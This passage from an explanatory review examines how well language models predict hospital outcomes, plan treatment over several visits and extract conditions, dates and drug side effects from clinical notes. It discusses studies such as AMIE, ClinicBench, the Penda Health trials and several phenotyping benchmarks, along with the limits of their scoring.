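The first comparison is the better test of whether early training on hospital notes helps, because both sides had learned from past cases. The advantage is moderate but useful, especially as a one-billion-parameter model is much cheaper to run than a 70-billion-parameter one. In the second comparison, only Lang1 had been trained on past outcomes, and the gap was sometimes much wider. Specialised models also did poorly zero-shot, so training on clinical text doesn't seem to be enough without examples of earlier patients' outcomes.

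How long Mrs Adler stays depends partly on how quickly her hospital arranges scans and home care, and whether her insurer pays depends on its rules. Even a model with extensive medical knowledge couldn't get this information from her notes. Death depends more on the illness itself, which may be why general models did better at predicting it. A stronger general model would probably interpret the notes better, but it would still lack the local information.

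The mortality result also suggests an explanation for BRIDGE's poor scores. A prompted model may identify the sickest patients fairly well but poorly estimate how many patients like them usually die. It would then rank patients well but still predict far too many deaths, as Gemini appears to have done. The two studies used different patients, so this is only a plausible explanation, but a hospital could easily test it by prompting the model for risk estimates and choosing its own threshold.

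Lang1 had an advantage because it was trained on records from the same hospital group that supplied the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues partly address this by showing that the model also transfers to an outside health system and to other clinical tasks. They also found that fine-tuning on several tasks together improved results on others, so a hospital with few examples of one outcome might improve its predictions somewhat by also fine-tuning on its data for another.

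Before Lang1, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models trained on clinical notes beat general models that had used a similar amount of computing. PubMedGPT, which was trained on medical articles, did not outperform much smaller models trained on notes. Journal articles describe diseases well but contain little shorthand like Mrs Adler's "SOB 3/7".

### Comparisons with conventional prediction models

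Many existing prediction models use structured data rather than text, such as age, diagnosis codes, vital signs and laboratory values. They learn from past patients which combinations tend to precede an outcome. A prompted language model is worth using for prediction only if it predicts better than these models, or at least as well with less preparation.

The evidence so far mostly favours the conventional models over plain prompting. *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of language models on prognosis tasks, cites earlier work that found language models less effective at clinical prediction than machine-learning models trained on local data. The NYU results agree with this, although that comparison was between language models.

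A language model can still be a useful part of a trained system. *LLM4EHR* (2026) uses one to connect a patient's measurements over time with the sequence of medical events in the record, then trains the combined system to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. The system had the best overall results on two datasets, ahead of models trained only on the measurements. Its advantage was smaller for length of stay. This is the strongest result here in favour of language models, but it doesn't support asking a chatbot to predict death from a table of vital signs.

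The conventional models used for comparison in these studies can also be rather weak. *RePrompT* (2026), which combines a language model with a model of structured records, includes three established ones. Their AUROCs on two MIMIC databases range from 0.58 to 0.67 for readmission and from 0.60 to 0.67 for mortality. A new method can beat scores this low without being good enough to guide care.

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers name the same model and database. For predicting mortality in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, a conventional model called Deepr scores 0.667 in *RePrompT* and 0.755 in *PyHealth 2.0*. RETAIN, another conventional model, scores 0.601 in *RePrompT* and 0.725 in *PyHealth 2.0*. The scores differ even though *RePrompT* took its conventional models from the PyHealth toolkit, probably because the papers included different patients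 and set up the task differently. *RePrompT*, for instance, excludes patients with only one recorded visit.

When an outcome is rare, a model can have a decent AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients die, and a model flags 70% of those who die and 20% of those who survive. It catches 21 deaths and raises 194 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is correct. Researchers can show this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as the threshold for an alarm falls. A random ranking scores about the share of patients who have the outcome. On MIMIC-IV mortality, the three conventional models in *RePrompT* score only about 0.03 on this measure, although their AUROCs are above 0.60.

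A hospital that wants to know whether a language model would improve its predictions should test it and its existing model on the same past patients, using predictions made at the same point in each stay. It should also count how many alarms each model raises for every death or readmission it correctly predicts.

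## Planning treatment over several visits

After Mrs Adler's diagnosis, her ward doctor still had to choose an antibiotic, replace it after the rash and plan her discharge. Researchers call this kind of decision-making management reasoning.

Specialists now rate a language model's treatment plans at least as highly as those of primary care doctors, though only for patients played by actors. In real clinics, a model that checked clinicians' work reduced treatment errors, but two studies totalling almost 50,000 visits haven't shown that patients did better as a result.

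### Why two good doctors can choose differently

In *Management reasoning scripts*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) define management reasoning as combining clinical information, medical knowledge, preferences and circumstances to make decisions about one patient. These include decisions about treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources.

*Management Reasoning* (2019), an article on medical education, contrasts planning treatment with diagnosis, which is usually right or wrong. There are usually several reasonable management plans, and the doctor has to negotiate one with the patient and adjust it as things change.

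Doxycycline was a sensible second antibiotic for Mrs Adler, but clarithromycin could have been too. Her care can depend on facts that don't affect whether she has pneumonia. If she were taking simvastatin for her cholesterol, doxycycline would be better, because clarithromycin can raise simvastatin to harmful levels. If she lived alone, a cautious doctor might keep her in hospital for another night.

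It is hard to build a reference standard when several treatments suit a patient equally well. If three drugs are equally good and each doctor picks one at random, two doctors will agree a third of the time. A model scored against one doctor's prescription will then get about 33%, even if all its choices are good. A fixed answer key can also mark good choices wrong, which affects the management questions in the MSD teaching cases.

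The name of the drug is also only part of the plan. Cook and colleagues studied ten videos of staged consultations. In one of the least effective consultations, the doctor fluently explained the reason for treatment, recommended a drug, listed its side effects, arranged follow-up and ended the visit without letting the patient speak. A grader who saw only the prescription could easily have given the consultation full marks.

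Experts can instead judge each plan on its merits. This allows for several good answers, but the score depends on the experts' opinions.

### AMIE's two agents

Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, used expert judgement to test AMIE, a research system from Google. An earlier version of AMIE interviewed patients and suggested diagnoses. The new version also plans their care over several visits, using two agents built on the Gemini 1.5 Flash model.

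The dialogue agent talks with the patient. For each reply, it plans what to ask or explain, writes a draft and revises it, all within a few seconds. It also keeps a summary of the patient's history, likely diagnoses and current plan from one visit to the next.

The management agent is slower, taking up to a minute. It has access to 627 clinical guideline documents, which together are too long for the model to read at once, so it writes up to five search queries and reads the best matches in full, about six documents on average. It then drafts four plans and merges them into one. A fixed output format requires it to analyse the patient, set goals and cite guidelines for its recommendations.

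### One hundred scenarios with three visits each

Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India, who had a median of nine years' experience after training. Clinicians in the two countries wrote 100 scenarios across five specialty areas, such as cardiology and gastroenterology. In many scenarios, the patient wasn't fully truthful or had several conditions that required trade-offs.

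An actor played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each time, the actor had three consultations by text chat, with new symptoms and test results at the second and third. After every visit, AMIE and the doctor each filled in a questionnaire on the diagnosis, tests, treatment and follow-up. The doctors could consult the same guidelines for as long as they liked after the chat.

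Thirty specialists rated the plans, three for each case, without knowing whether a plan came from AMIE or a doctor. They judged whether each plan was appropriate, precise and in line with guidelines. Liévin and colleagues used the median of the three ratings, so a plan passed if at least two specialists approved of it.

The table shows the share of plans that passed, with AMIE first and the doctors second:

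| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% v 72% | 96% v 80% | 98% v 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% v 66% | 90% v 62% | 94% v 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% v 62% | 95% v 65% | 95% v 67% |
| Applicable guidelines selected | 91% v 87% | 92% v 94% | 91% v 92% |

The differences are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last. The doctors found the right guidelines about as often as AMIE did, but their treatment plans followed those guidelines less closely. At the third visit, 97% of AMIE's plans were in line with the guidelines, compared with 79% of the doctors'.

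AMIE's largest lead over the doctors was in precision. A precise plan names the antibiotic, dose, route and duration, while a vague one might only recommend "an antibiotic". Some of this lead may be because busy doctors don't want to type much into a questionnaire. A hospital's ordering system wouldn't accept a prescription without a drug and a dose, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice. But vagueness can't explain all of the results, because at the third visit 98% of AMIE's plans were free of significant errors, compared with 89% of the doctors'.

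The specialists and actors also rated how well AMIE and the doctors handled things such as shared decision-making and monitoring. The rating form covers ten of the 12 features of management reasoning that Cook's group identified in *Management reasoning: Empirical Determination of Key Features*. Across 51 comparisons, AMIE had the higher rating in a median of 47% of cases and the doctors in 7%, with about half tied. One of the two features Liévin and colleagues left out was knowledge of how the local care system works, because it would be specific to each setting. A general model is likely to be weak on this, as the NYU Langone results on length of stay suggest.

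### What patient actors leave out

Patient actors, whom medical schools use to examine trainees, let researchers present the same case to AMIE and a doctor. But the scenario's writers decided in advance how the patient would respond to treatment and what the tests would show. The study therefore tested whether AMIE could revise a plan when it received new information, but not whether its first plan would have helped or harmed a real patient.

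Liévin and colleagues list several other limitations. The scenarios had definitive answers and involved little searching through old records. Visits set weeks apart took place a day or two apart, which probably helped the doctors remember the case. Nobody could examine the patient or hear the patient's tone of voice. The guidelines were British, so doctors from Canada and India may not have known them well. The researchers conclude that AMIE isn't ready for clinical care.

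It is also unclear how much of the performance depends on AMIE's design. In simulated consultations scored by a model, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash improved little or not at all when given AMIE's added components. A hospital might therefore get similar plans from a current general model with access to its guidelines, though nobody has tested that with specialists and actors.

### Multiple-choice questions about medicines

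AMIE did worse on RxQA, a multiple-choice test in the same paper. It has 600 questions about medicines, each with four options, based on American and British drug references. With access to those references, AMIE got 73.8% of the easier questions and 57.9% of the harder ones right. The doctors scored 67.4% and 47.8% when they had the relevant drug information, and only the difference on the harder questions was significant.

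AMIE scored higher when it wrote its own treatment plan than when it chose from four answers, the reverse of the usual pattern. One reason is that Liévin and colleagues chose questions that Gemini could answer only when given the drug's label. Another is that a specialist can approve any good plan, while a multiple-choice question has only one correct answer.

### ClinicBench's low treatment scores

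An older test of open-ended treatment decisions produced far lower scores. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced ClinicBench and used it to test 22 models, of which GPT-4 did best. For the treatment task, they asked each model to list suitable drugs for the patients in 796 conversations with doctors, and compared the answers with the drugs the doctors had recommended.

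Every model had an F1 score below 20%. GPT-4 scored 18.6, Llama-3-70B 10.2, GPT-3.5 7.3 and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, 2.6. In the same study, GPT-4 scored 83.4 on American medical licensing exam questions. Liu and colleagues concluded that models needed considerable improvement before they could help with real clinical decisions, which don't come with answer options.

But the task and the reference standard don't match. The task was to recommend all the appropriate drugs, while the reference contains only those that one doctor chose. Suppose the doctor recommended one drug and a model lists ten, all suitable, including the doctor's. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/10, so:

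F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.18

A faultless answer to the question would therefore score about the same as GPT-4 did. Judging by the score alone, GPT-4's lists could have been anything from poor to very good.

The scoring method explains much less of the worst models' low scores. Vicuna-7B scored 2.6. If it had always included the doctor's single drug, it would have had to list about 76 drugs per patient to score that low. It must usually have missed the doctor's choice, or perhaps given it under another name.

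Liu and colleagues acknowledge that F1 doesn't measure clinical usefulness. They had experts compare the models' hospital summaries and patient instructions, but not their treatment recommendations, so we don't know how many of GPT-4's suggestions a specialist would have accepted.

The gap between 18.6 on ClinicBench and AMIE's 87–94% for appropriate treatment is therefore a poor measure of progress. AMIE used a newer model, could read guidelines and question a patient, and was scored far more leniently. The scoring probably accounts for much of the gap, and researchers could measure how much by asking specialists to rate GPT-4's old answers.

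### Treatment errors in Nairobi clinics

The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. It doesn't write treatment plans. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

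Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose fever and stuffy nose looked like a cold to clinical officer Vyonne Njeri. A yellow alert from the tool advised her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

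Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda had randomly given the tool to half of its clinicians. Doctors who knew nothing about the tool reviewed the notes from a sample of visits and found 12.7% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, or one fewer for every 14 visits. These figures imply that the reviewers saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

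Those error rates are startlingly high, and they depend heavily on who was judging. Two doctors reviewing the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). Their disagreement makes the rates hard to interpret, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because the reviewers didn't know who had used the tool.

More seriously, the reviewers saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in how well they recorded their decisions. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis. The benefit also seems to have depended on Penda coaching clinicians and tracking how often they left red alerts unresolved. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, which wasn't statistically significant, but it grew after Penda began this work.

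A later randomised trial, which OpenAI did not help design or analyse, also found better treatment decisions. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Six Kenyan family physicians judged 2,000 of the visits, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But several decisions did not clearly improve, including those about antibiotics for fever and starting treatment for high blood pressure.

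The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

### Patient outcomes in the same clinics

Better decisions did not measurably improve patients' health. In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said about a week later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

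Agweyu and colleagues followed up nearly all patients. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing more advanced care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

The raw count of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the 23% refers to the adjusted odds, not the number of failures. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the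 tool may have had no effect.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that officers could ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Hospital patients are sicker and have bad outcomes more often, so a trial on the wards could be much smaller. But the benefit might also be smaller, because hospital doctors have more training than clinical officers and may make fewer of the errors that the tool catches.

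## Extracting conditions, timing and causes from notes

A tool that checks treatment decisions, like the one in the Nairobi clinics, can only use facts it finds in the record. If a doctor mentioned a drug reaction halfway through a long note last year, a person or a program has to find that sentence and work out which drug it concerns. Researchers choosing patients for a study and regulators looking for side effects need the same kind of facts.

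Models do nearly as well as trained people at deciding whether a condition from a short list appears in a note. They do much worse when they also have to return the exact words, date the condition and link it to a cause. Part of that drop comes from misreading the note and part from annotation rules that the model wasn't given.

### Six decisions about one cough

Suppose Mrs Adler visits an outpatient clinic a few months after her pneumonia, and the doctor writes:

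> 14 April. Started ramipril 3 March for high blood pressure. Dry cough two weeks later, no wheeze. Ramipril stopped today. Sister has asthma.

To turn this into data that a computer can search, a model has to make six decisions about each finding:

| Decision | Dry cough | Wheeze | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text span | "Dry cough" | "wheeze" | "asthma" |
| Entity type | Symptom | Symptom | Disease |
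| Negation | Present | Absent | Present |
| Whose condition | Mrs Adler's | Mrs Adler's | Her sister's |
| Time | From 17 March | On 14 April | Unknown |
| Causal link | Probably ramipril | None | None |

The span is the exact text that names the finding. "Cough" and "dry cough two weeks later" would also be reasonable answers.

A single word often determines whether a note means that a condition is present, and who has it. A model that overlooks "no" would record that Mrs Adler has a wheeze, and one that overlooks "sister" would record that she has asthma. Together, the two mistakes would convincingly but falsely suggest that she has a chronic lung disease.

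"Two weeks later" counts from the day she started ramipril, which gives 17 March. Counting from the note's date would wrongly give 28 April. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes the risk of this kind of error in notes about future appointments, where a model may recognise a time phrase but attach it to the wrong action or calculate the wrong date.

The causal link is the hardest part to decide, because the doctor never wrote that ramipril caused the cough. Most clinicians would infer the link, because ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug that commonly causes a dry cough, and the doctor stopped it at this visit. A hospital searching for possible side effects would want the model to infer the link too, but an auditor checking what doctors had recorded might not.

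Researchers have to settle such questions before scoring anything. Many follow i2b2, a series of American competitions that used hospital notes with the patients' identities removed. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* lists the i2b2 labels. A problem can be present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or "not associated with the patient", so one choice covers both negation and ownership. A treatment can improve, worsen or cause a problem, among other relations. But i2b2 marked these relations only within a sentence. Ramipril and the cough are in different sentences, so the right answer under that scheme would be no link.

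### How errors compound

Suppose a model has found the right words for a finding and makes each of the other five decisions correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of findings with every detail right is:

0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59

The note contains five drugs and problems: ramipril, high blood pressure, cough, wheeze and asthma. If each needs the same five decisions, and the model gets each decision right 90% of the time, the chance of no mistakes in the whole note is 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 7%. To get all five decisions right for 90% of drugs and problems, the model would need to get each decision right about 98% of the time.

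The share of fully correct findings is usually higher than this calculation suggests, because real errors aren't independent. One confusing sentence can cause several wrong decisions about the same finding, while findings from clear sentences are entirely correct. If all the errors fell on the same 10% of findings, the other 90% would be completely correct.

Models can score very low on symptom timelines when the scoring is strict. *CRAFT* (He, Arif and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reports of possible side effects from COVID-19 vaccines, which patients, health workers and manufacturers send to an American safety database. Each model was given a report and a ready-made list of its symptoms, and only had to sort the symptoms into groups that began at about the same time and put the groups in order. A typical report had about six symptoms in three groups.

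Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the whole timeline for 35% to 40% of 3,166 reports, depending on the prompt and the number of revisions. GPT-4.1 reached at most 36%, and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B about 21%. A timeline failed if even one symptom was in the wrong group. In one example, GPT-4.1 listed all the symptoms in a sensible order but put shingles and memory loss in the same group, while the reference placed them one after the other.

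Strict scoring is only part of the explanation, because the models also did fairly poorly on Kendall's tau, which gives partial credit. It compares the order of every pair of symptoms and runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. Claude's best result was 0.59.

Two human annotators agreed on 93% of the timelines, but this is probably too high a benchmark for the models, because the annotators were checking drafts rather than writing their own timelines. GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, drafted every timeline, and for the reports in this test the annotators kept about 90% of the drafts unchanged. GPT-4o mini would therefore score about 90% on a test where Claude scores 40% at best, and it is unlikely to be that much more skilled. More probably, many reports allow several reasonable timelines, and people who check a draft accept whichever one they see. If so, two people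 working independently would agree on fewer than 93% of the timelines, and the models' scores underestimate how often their timelines make sense.

He and colleagues also added a second step that checked each timeline and returned it with comments. GPT-4.1's score rose from 27% to 36% over several rounds. Claude hardly improved, and with some prompts its revisions made good first attempts worse.

### From a mention to a patient

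Phenotyping aims to identify which patients have a condition. A list of mentions doesn't show this by itself, so phenotyping usually requires a rule. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* describes typical rules as combining diagnoses, medications, laboratory results, procedures and demographic details to include some patients and exclude others. A rule for high blood pressure might require both a written diagnosis and a drug that treats it, such as ramipril. The drug alone wouldn't be enough, because doctors also prescribe ramipril for heart failure.

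The rule matters because patients have many notes. Suppose a model wrongly finds asthma in 2% of notes, and a patient without asthma has 20 of them. If one positive note is enough, the patient has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>) of being listed as having asthma. Requiring two positive notes cuts the chance to 6%, but misses patients whose asthma a doctor mentioned only once. The true figure may be higher than 6%, because staff copy text from one note into the next, and the model can make the same error on each copy.

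The best recent evidence on phenotyping comes from individual notes. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 100 notes chosen at random from a Chicago hospital's records of patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages nerves in the brain and spinal cord. The model decided whether each note supported each of 17 features, such as weakness, falls or bladder symptoms. It received written definitions of the features but no solved examples.

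A senior neurologist and a pre-medical student labelled the same notes independently. They agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 decisions, and the neurologist then settled the other 165, siding with the student in 72 of them. The result was the reference standard. These are averages across the 17 features:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.734 | 0.921 | 0.801 |
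| Student | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, run on a local computer | 0.599 | 0.852 | 0.690 |
| ClinPhen, a program based on term lists and rules | 0.723 | 0.587 | 0.621 |

GPT-5.2 found more of the features than either person but reported more that weren't in the reference. The comparison favours the two people because the reference consists of their own labels.

Hier and colleagues then reviewed the 83 features that GPT-5.2 had apparently reported by mistake. They judged 45 of them likely to be right, meaning that either both people had missed them or the neurologist had ruled them out. If those 45 count as correct, precision across all decisions rises from 0.76 to 0.89. This adjustment is somewhat generous to the model, because the reviewers could see the evidence it had quoted and nobody rechecked the two people's mistakes in the same way.

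The other 38 are more worrying for anyone planning to use the output unchecked. In 16 cases, the model reported a feature that the doctor had ruled out, as in "No ataxia". That is rare in 1,700 decisions, but even a strong model can evidently still misread negation. In six cases, it treated a past problem as a current one. In four, it inferred a symptom from a drug, such as spasticity (stiff muscles) from a prescription for baclofen. The remaining 12 rested on weak hints, such as a place on a therapist's waiting list.

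Expertise affected the human labels too. The student marked overactive reflexes in one note and the neurologist marked them in five, and their agreement on this feature was no better than chance. GPT-5.2 marked them in six notes and agreed almost perfectly with the neurologist (kappa 0.90).

This is the strongest evidence here against the view that models are poor at extracting facts from notes. But the task avoided most of the six decisions. The model had a closed list of conditions with definitions, and for each one it only had to answer yes or no for the whole note. Hier and colleagues did not score the exact words it quoted or ask for dates, severity or codes. They also left out notes of 600 words or fewer, many of which lack a full history and examination. They turned an extraction problem into 17 small classification problems. A hospital can often do the same when it only needs to know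 which patients have a condition, such as a history of falls, and not where the note mentions it.

However, a closed list doesn't guarantee a high score. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models, none newer than early 2025, on yes-or-no questions about 29 conditions in 380 notes from two American hospitals. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, 72.5%, with a recall of 75.6% and a precision of 69.7%. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 72.2%, with higher precision and lower recall.

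Results varied widely between conditions. The Claude and GPT models averaged about 93% for high blood pressure and made no mistakes on HIV, although only 12 notes were positive for it. For drug abuse, they scored about 77%, while the open models averaged between 12% and 18%. HIV is easy partly because doctors name it in a standard way. For other conditions, the reader may have to infer the diagnosis from a drug or a test result.

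Some of the missing points may reflect the reference standard. A medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident those from the other, with a senior radiologist checking some of their work. No note was labelled twice, so the level of agreement between labellers is unknown. The prompt also didn't tell the models whether to count past conditions.

Weaker models mostly fail by answering yes too often. The smallest model in one family, with half a billion parameters, reached 100% recall and 15% precision, which is what a program would get by answering yes to every question. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, found a milder version of this problem in the records of 10,659 patients in Calgary. Llama 3.2 3B found 97% of the conditions that human reviewers had recorded, but only 40%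 of the conditions it reported were right. Among the open models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, larger ones improved mainly in precision. A small model may therefore be good enough to select records for a person to check, but a list of patients that it produces alone will contain many mistakes.

### Dating events and putting them in order

Placing an event in time can require ordering two events, linking an event to a time expression, or converting that expression into a calendar date. *Knowledge-rich temporal relation identification and classification in clinical notes* gives the example of a patient ready for discharge on "postoperative day 3". The model has to link the discharge to that phrase and then find the date of the operation, which may be pages away.

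The standard test since 2012 has been an i2b2 collection of 310 discharge summaries, in which annotators marked events, times and the relations between them. The main relations are before, after and overlap. *Identifying direct temporal relations between time and events from clinical notes* reports that two experts agreed, with a kappa of 0.80, when labelling the direct links between times and events in these summaries. About 71% of the relations it reports are overlaps, so a program that always answered "overlap" would often be right.

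Models trained on the collection's labelled examples do well. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction* (2024), a trained version of GatorTron, a medical language model, had an F1 of 89.5%, nearly four points above the previous best. *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency* (2024) found that prompted models scored about 20 points lower than trained ones on average.

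More recent prompted models still perform poorly on this task. *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction* (Bannour, Assié and colleagues, 2026) adapted the i2b2 summaries to the practical task of finding which dates in the text belong to a given problem, test or treatment. The best model, Qwen2.5 with 73 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.40 when the prompt included a list of every time expression in the document, and 0.31 with the text alone.

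The 89.5% and 40% scores come from different versions of the task, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much training helps. Still, 40% is low. The summaries contain many events and dates, and Bannour and colleagues found that the model tended to infer plausible links that weren't there. They also suspect that some links counted as wrong were correct but missing from the reference.

The same method worked better on French hospital reports, with a best F1 of 0.73 for dating rare disease diagnoses and 0.61 for dating symptoms and other findings. The distance between a finding and its date seems to explain much of the difficulty. Qwen2.5 scored as high as 0.82 when the two were within about 100 characters of each other, but between 0.29 and 0.36 when they were more than 2,000 characters (roughly a page) apart. Trained systems also struggle with long distances. Chaturvedi, Baghershahi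 and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Relation Extraction in Clinical Texts*, built one to connect distant parts of a document. It improved on earlier results for long-distance relations by up to 8.9%, but they still call these relations a formidable challenge.

Some mistakes would be obvious to any reader. When a line began with a date and a weight measurement, Qwen2.5 often applied that date to later events too. When a report gave only "July", the step that converts expressions into calendar dates returned July of year 1.

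*From annotation to adaptation* (Andrew, Potier and colleagues, 2026) treated detecting a link between a finding and a time as a separate task from naming the link, using 490 reports from a hospital in Paris. In the first task, a model had to decide which pairs of findings and times were related. Only about 10% of the 24,291 possible pairs in the test were. With solved examples in the prompt, a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters found 87% of the related pairs, but only 35% of the pairs it returned were right. CamemBERT-bio, a much smaller French medical model that the team trained on the task, found 93% of the related pairs, and 52% of the pairs it returned were right.

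In the next step, the models received only pairs that really were related and had to name the relation. Their F1 scores appear here beside the agreement between two human annotators:

| Relation of the finding to the time | Human agreement | Mistral with examples | Trained CamemBERT-bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began earlier and was still going on | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Began then | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
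| Overlapped, exact timing unclear | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Ended then | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Agreement between humans is a practical ceiling for a model's score. If two trained people reach an F1 of 0.71 with each other, a model that scores 0.71 against one of them matches the other. Here both models score above that ceiling for overlaps, but their task was easier because the annotators had to find the times and the related pairs themselves, and any disagreement about those lowered their agreement score.

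Naming the relation is the easier step once the right pairs are known. Andrew and colleagues estimate that running the two steps together lowers the trained model's F1 by 0.05 to 0.10. That estimate looks too small, because nearly half the pairs from the first step are wrong. Even with a perfect second step, the overall F1 couldn't exceed 0.67.

The low score for endings comes from only 32 test cases, and the relation is also rare in the training data. This weakness matters because the end of a symptom can be important evidence. If Mrs Adler's cough clears up soon after she stops ramipril, the drug was probably the cause.

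Nearly all the language models in these timing studies are open models that run on a hospital's own computers, often because the records can't be sent outside the hospital. None is newer than 2025, so the best current systems may do considerably better.

### Linking a drug to a side effect

Causal links are harder for people to identify than the facts they connect. *Generalizability of machine learning methods in detecting adverse drug events* reports how well annotators agreed on notes about immune checkpoint inhibitors, a group of cancer drugs. Their agreement, measured by F-score, was 99% for the drugs and 95% for the adverse events, but only 71% for which drug had caused which event. If the links had been as clear as the facts, agreement on them would have been around 94%, so most of the disagreement must be about causation.

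A model that scores 71% on such links may therefore be about as good as a trained person. Putting its links straight into patients' allergy lists would still be risky, because a second trained person would dispute many of them.

These annotators marked 332 links, of which 51 (15%) joined a drug and an event in different sentences. A system that looks only within sentences, as the older i2b2 scheme does, would miss those links, as well as the link between Mrs Adler's cough and her drug.

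Models score much higher on broader questions here too. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2025) trained several smaller language models on summaries for elderly patients. F1 reached 0.943 when a model had to find broad types of adverse event anywhere in a document, but dropped to as low as 0.675 when it had to find each mention and assign it to a finer category. Rare events were especially difficult. A hospital could use the document-level output to count patients who had a bleed, but a study of which drug caused each bleed would need much more detail than either kind of output provides.

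### Annotation rules and solved examples

Annotators follow written guidelines, and many of the rules are arbitrary. In the guidelines that Andrew and colleagues wrote, the annotator marks only "two months" in the French for "two months ago", but includes "after" in "after a stroke". The annotator also marks "since" as part of a duration, and puts dates without a year in a separate category from dates with one. Each rule is sensible enough, but a model could not work them out from medical knowledge and the note alone.

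People without a shared rule disagree in the same way. In *Development of a Pipeline for Adverse Drug Reaction Identification in Clinical Notes*, two researchers labelled 988 notes. They agreed on whether a note described a drug reaction for about 91% of them. When they had to copy out the reaction and the drug, their answers differed for 22% of the notes, mostly because one had included an adjective or adverb that the other had left out. For example, one might write "dry cough" and the other "cough". In *Identifying Adverse Events in Outpatients With Prostate Cancer Using Pharmaceutical Care Records*, annotators couldn't agree whether "gastrointestinal symptoms, hypoglycemia" was one item or two.

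Solved examples show a model how to apply these rules, and Wu and colleagues give this as the reason that few-shot prompting improved extraction on BRIDGE. In the French reports, examples raised Mistral's F1 for finding dates from 0.80 to 0.91. Simplifying the rules also helped. Mistral scored 0.91 when all dates counted as one category, but only 0.58 for the dates of past visits, one of the finer categories in the guidelines. A hospital that needs only the dates would do better not to ask the model to categorise them.

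Bannour and colleagues provide a rough measure of how many apparent errors come from the scoring rules. A person reread the dates that Qwen2.5 returned and judged whether each was correct in context. For rare disease diagnoses, precision rose from 0.61 under exact matching to 0.85 in the same test, so about 60% of the apparent errors were acceptable answers. Some involved a second name for the same disease, which the reference treated as a separate item. For symptoms and other findings, in the setting where the reviewer judged the model most accurate, precision rose from 0.52 to 0.71. The reviewer accepted about 40% of those apparent errors, but nearly three in ten of the returned dates were still wrong. The rereading covered only the dates that the model returned, so it doesn't measure how many the model missed.

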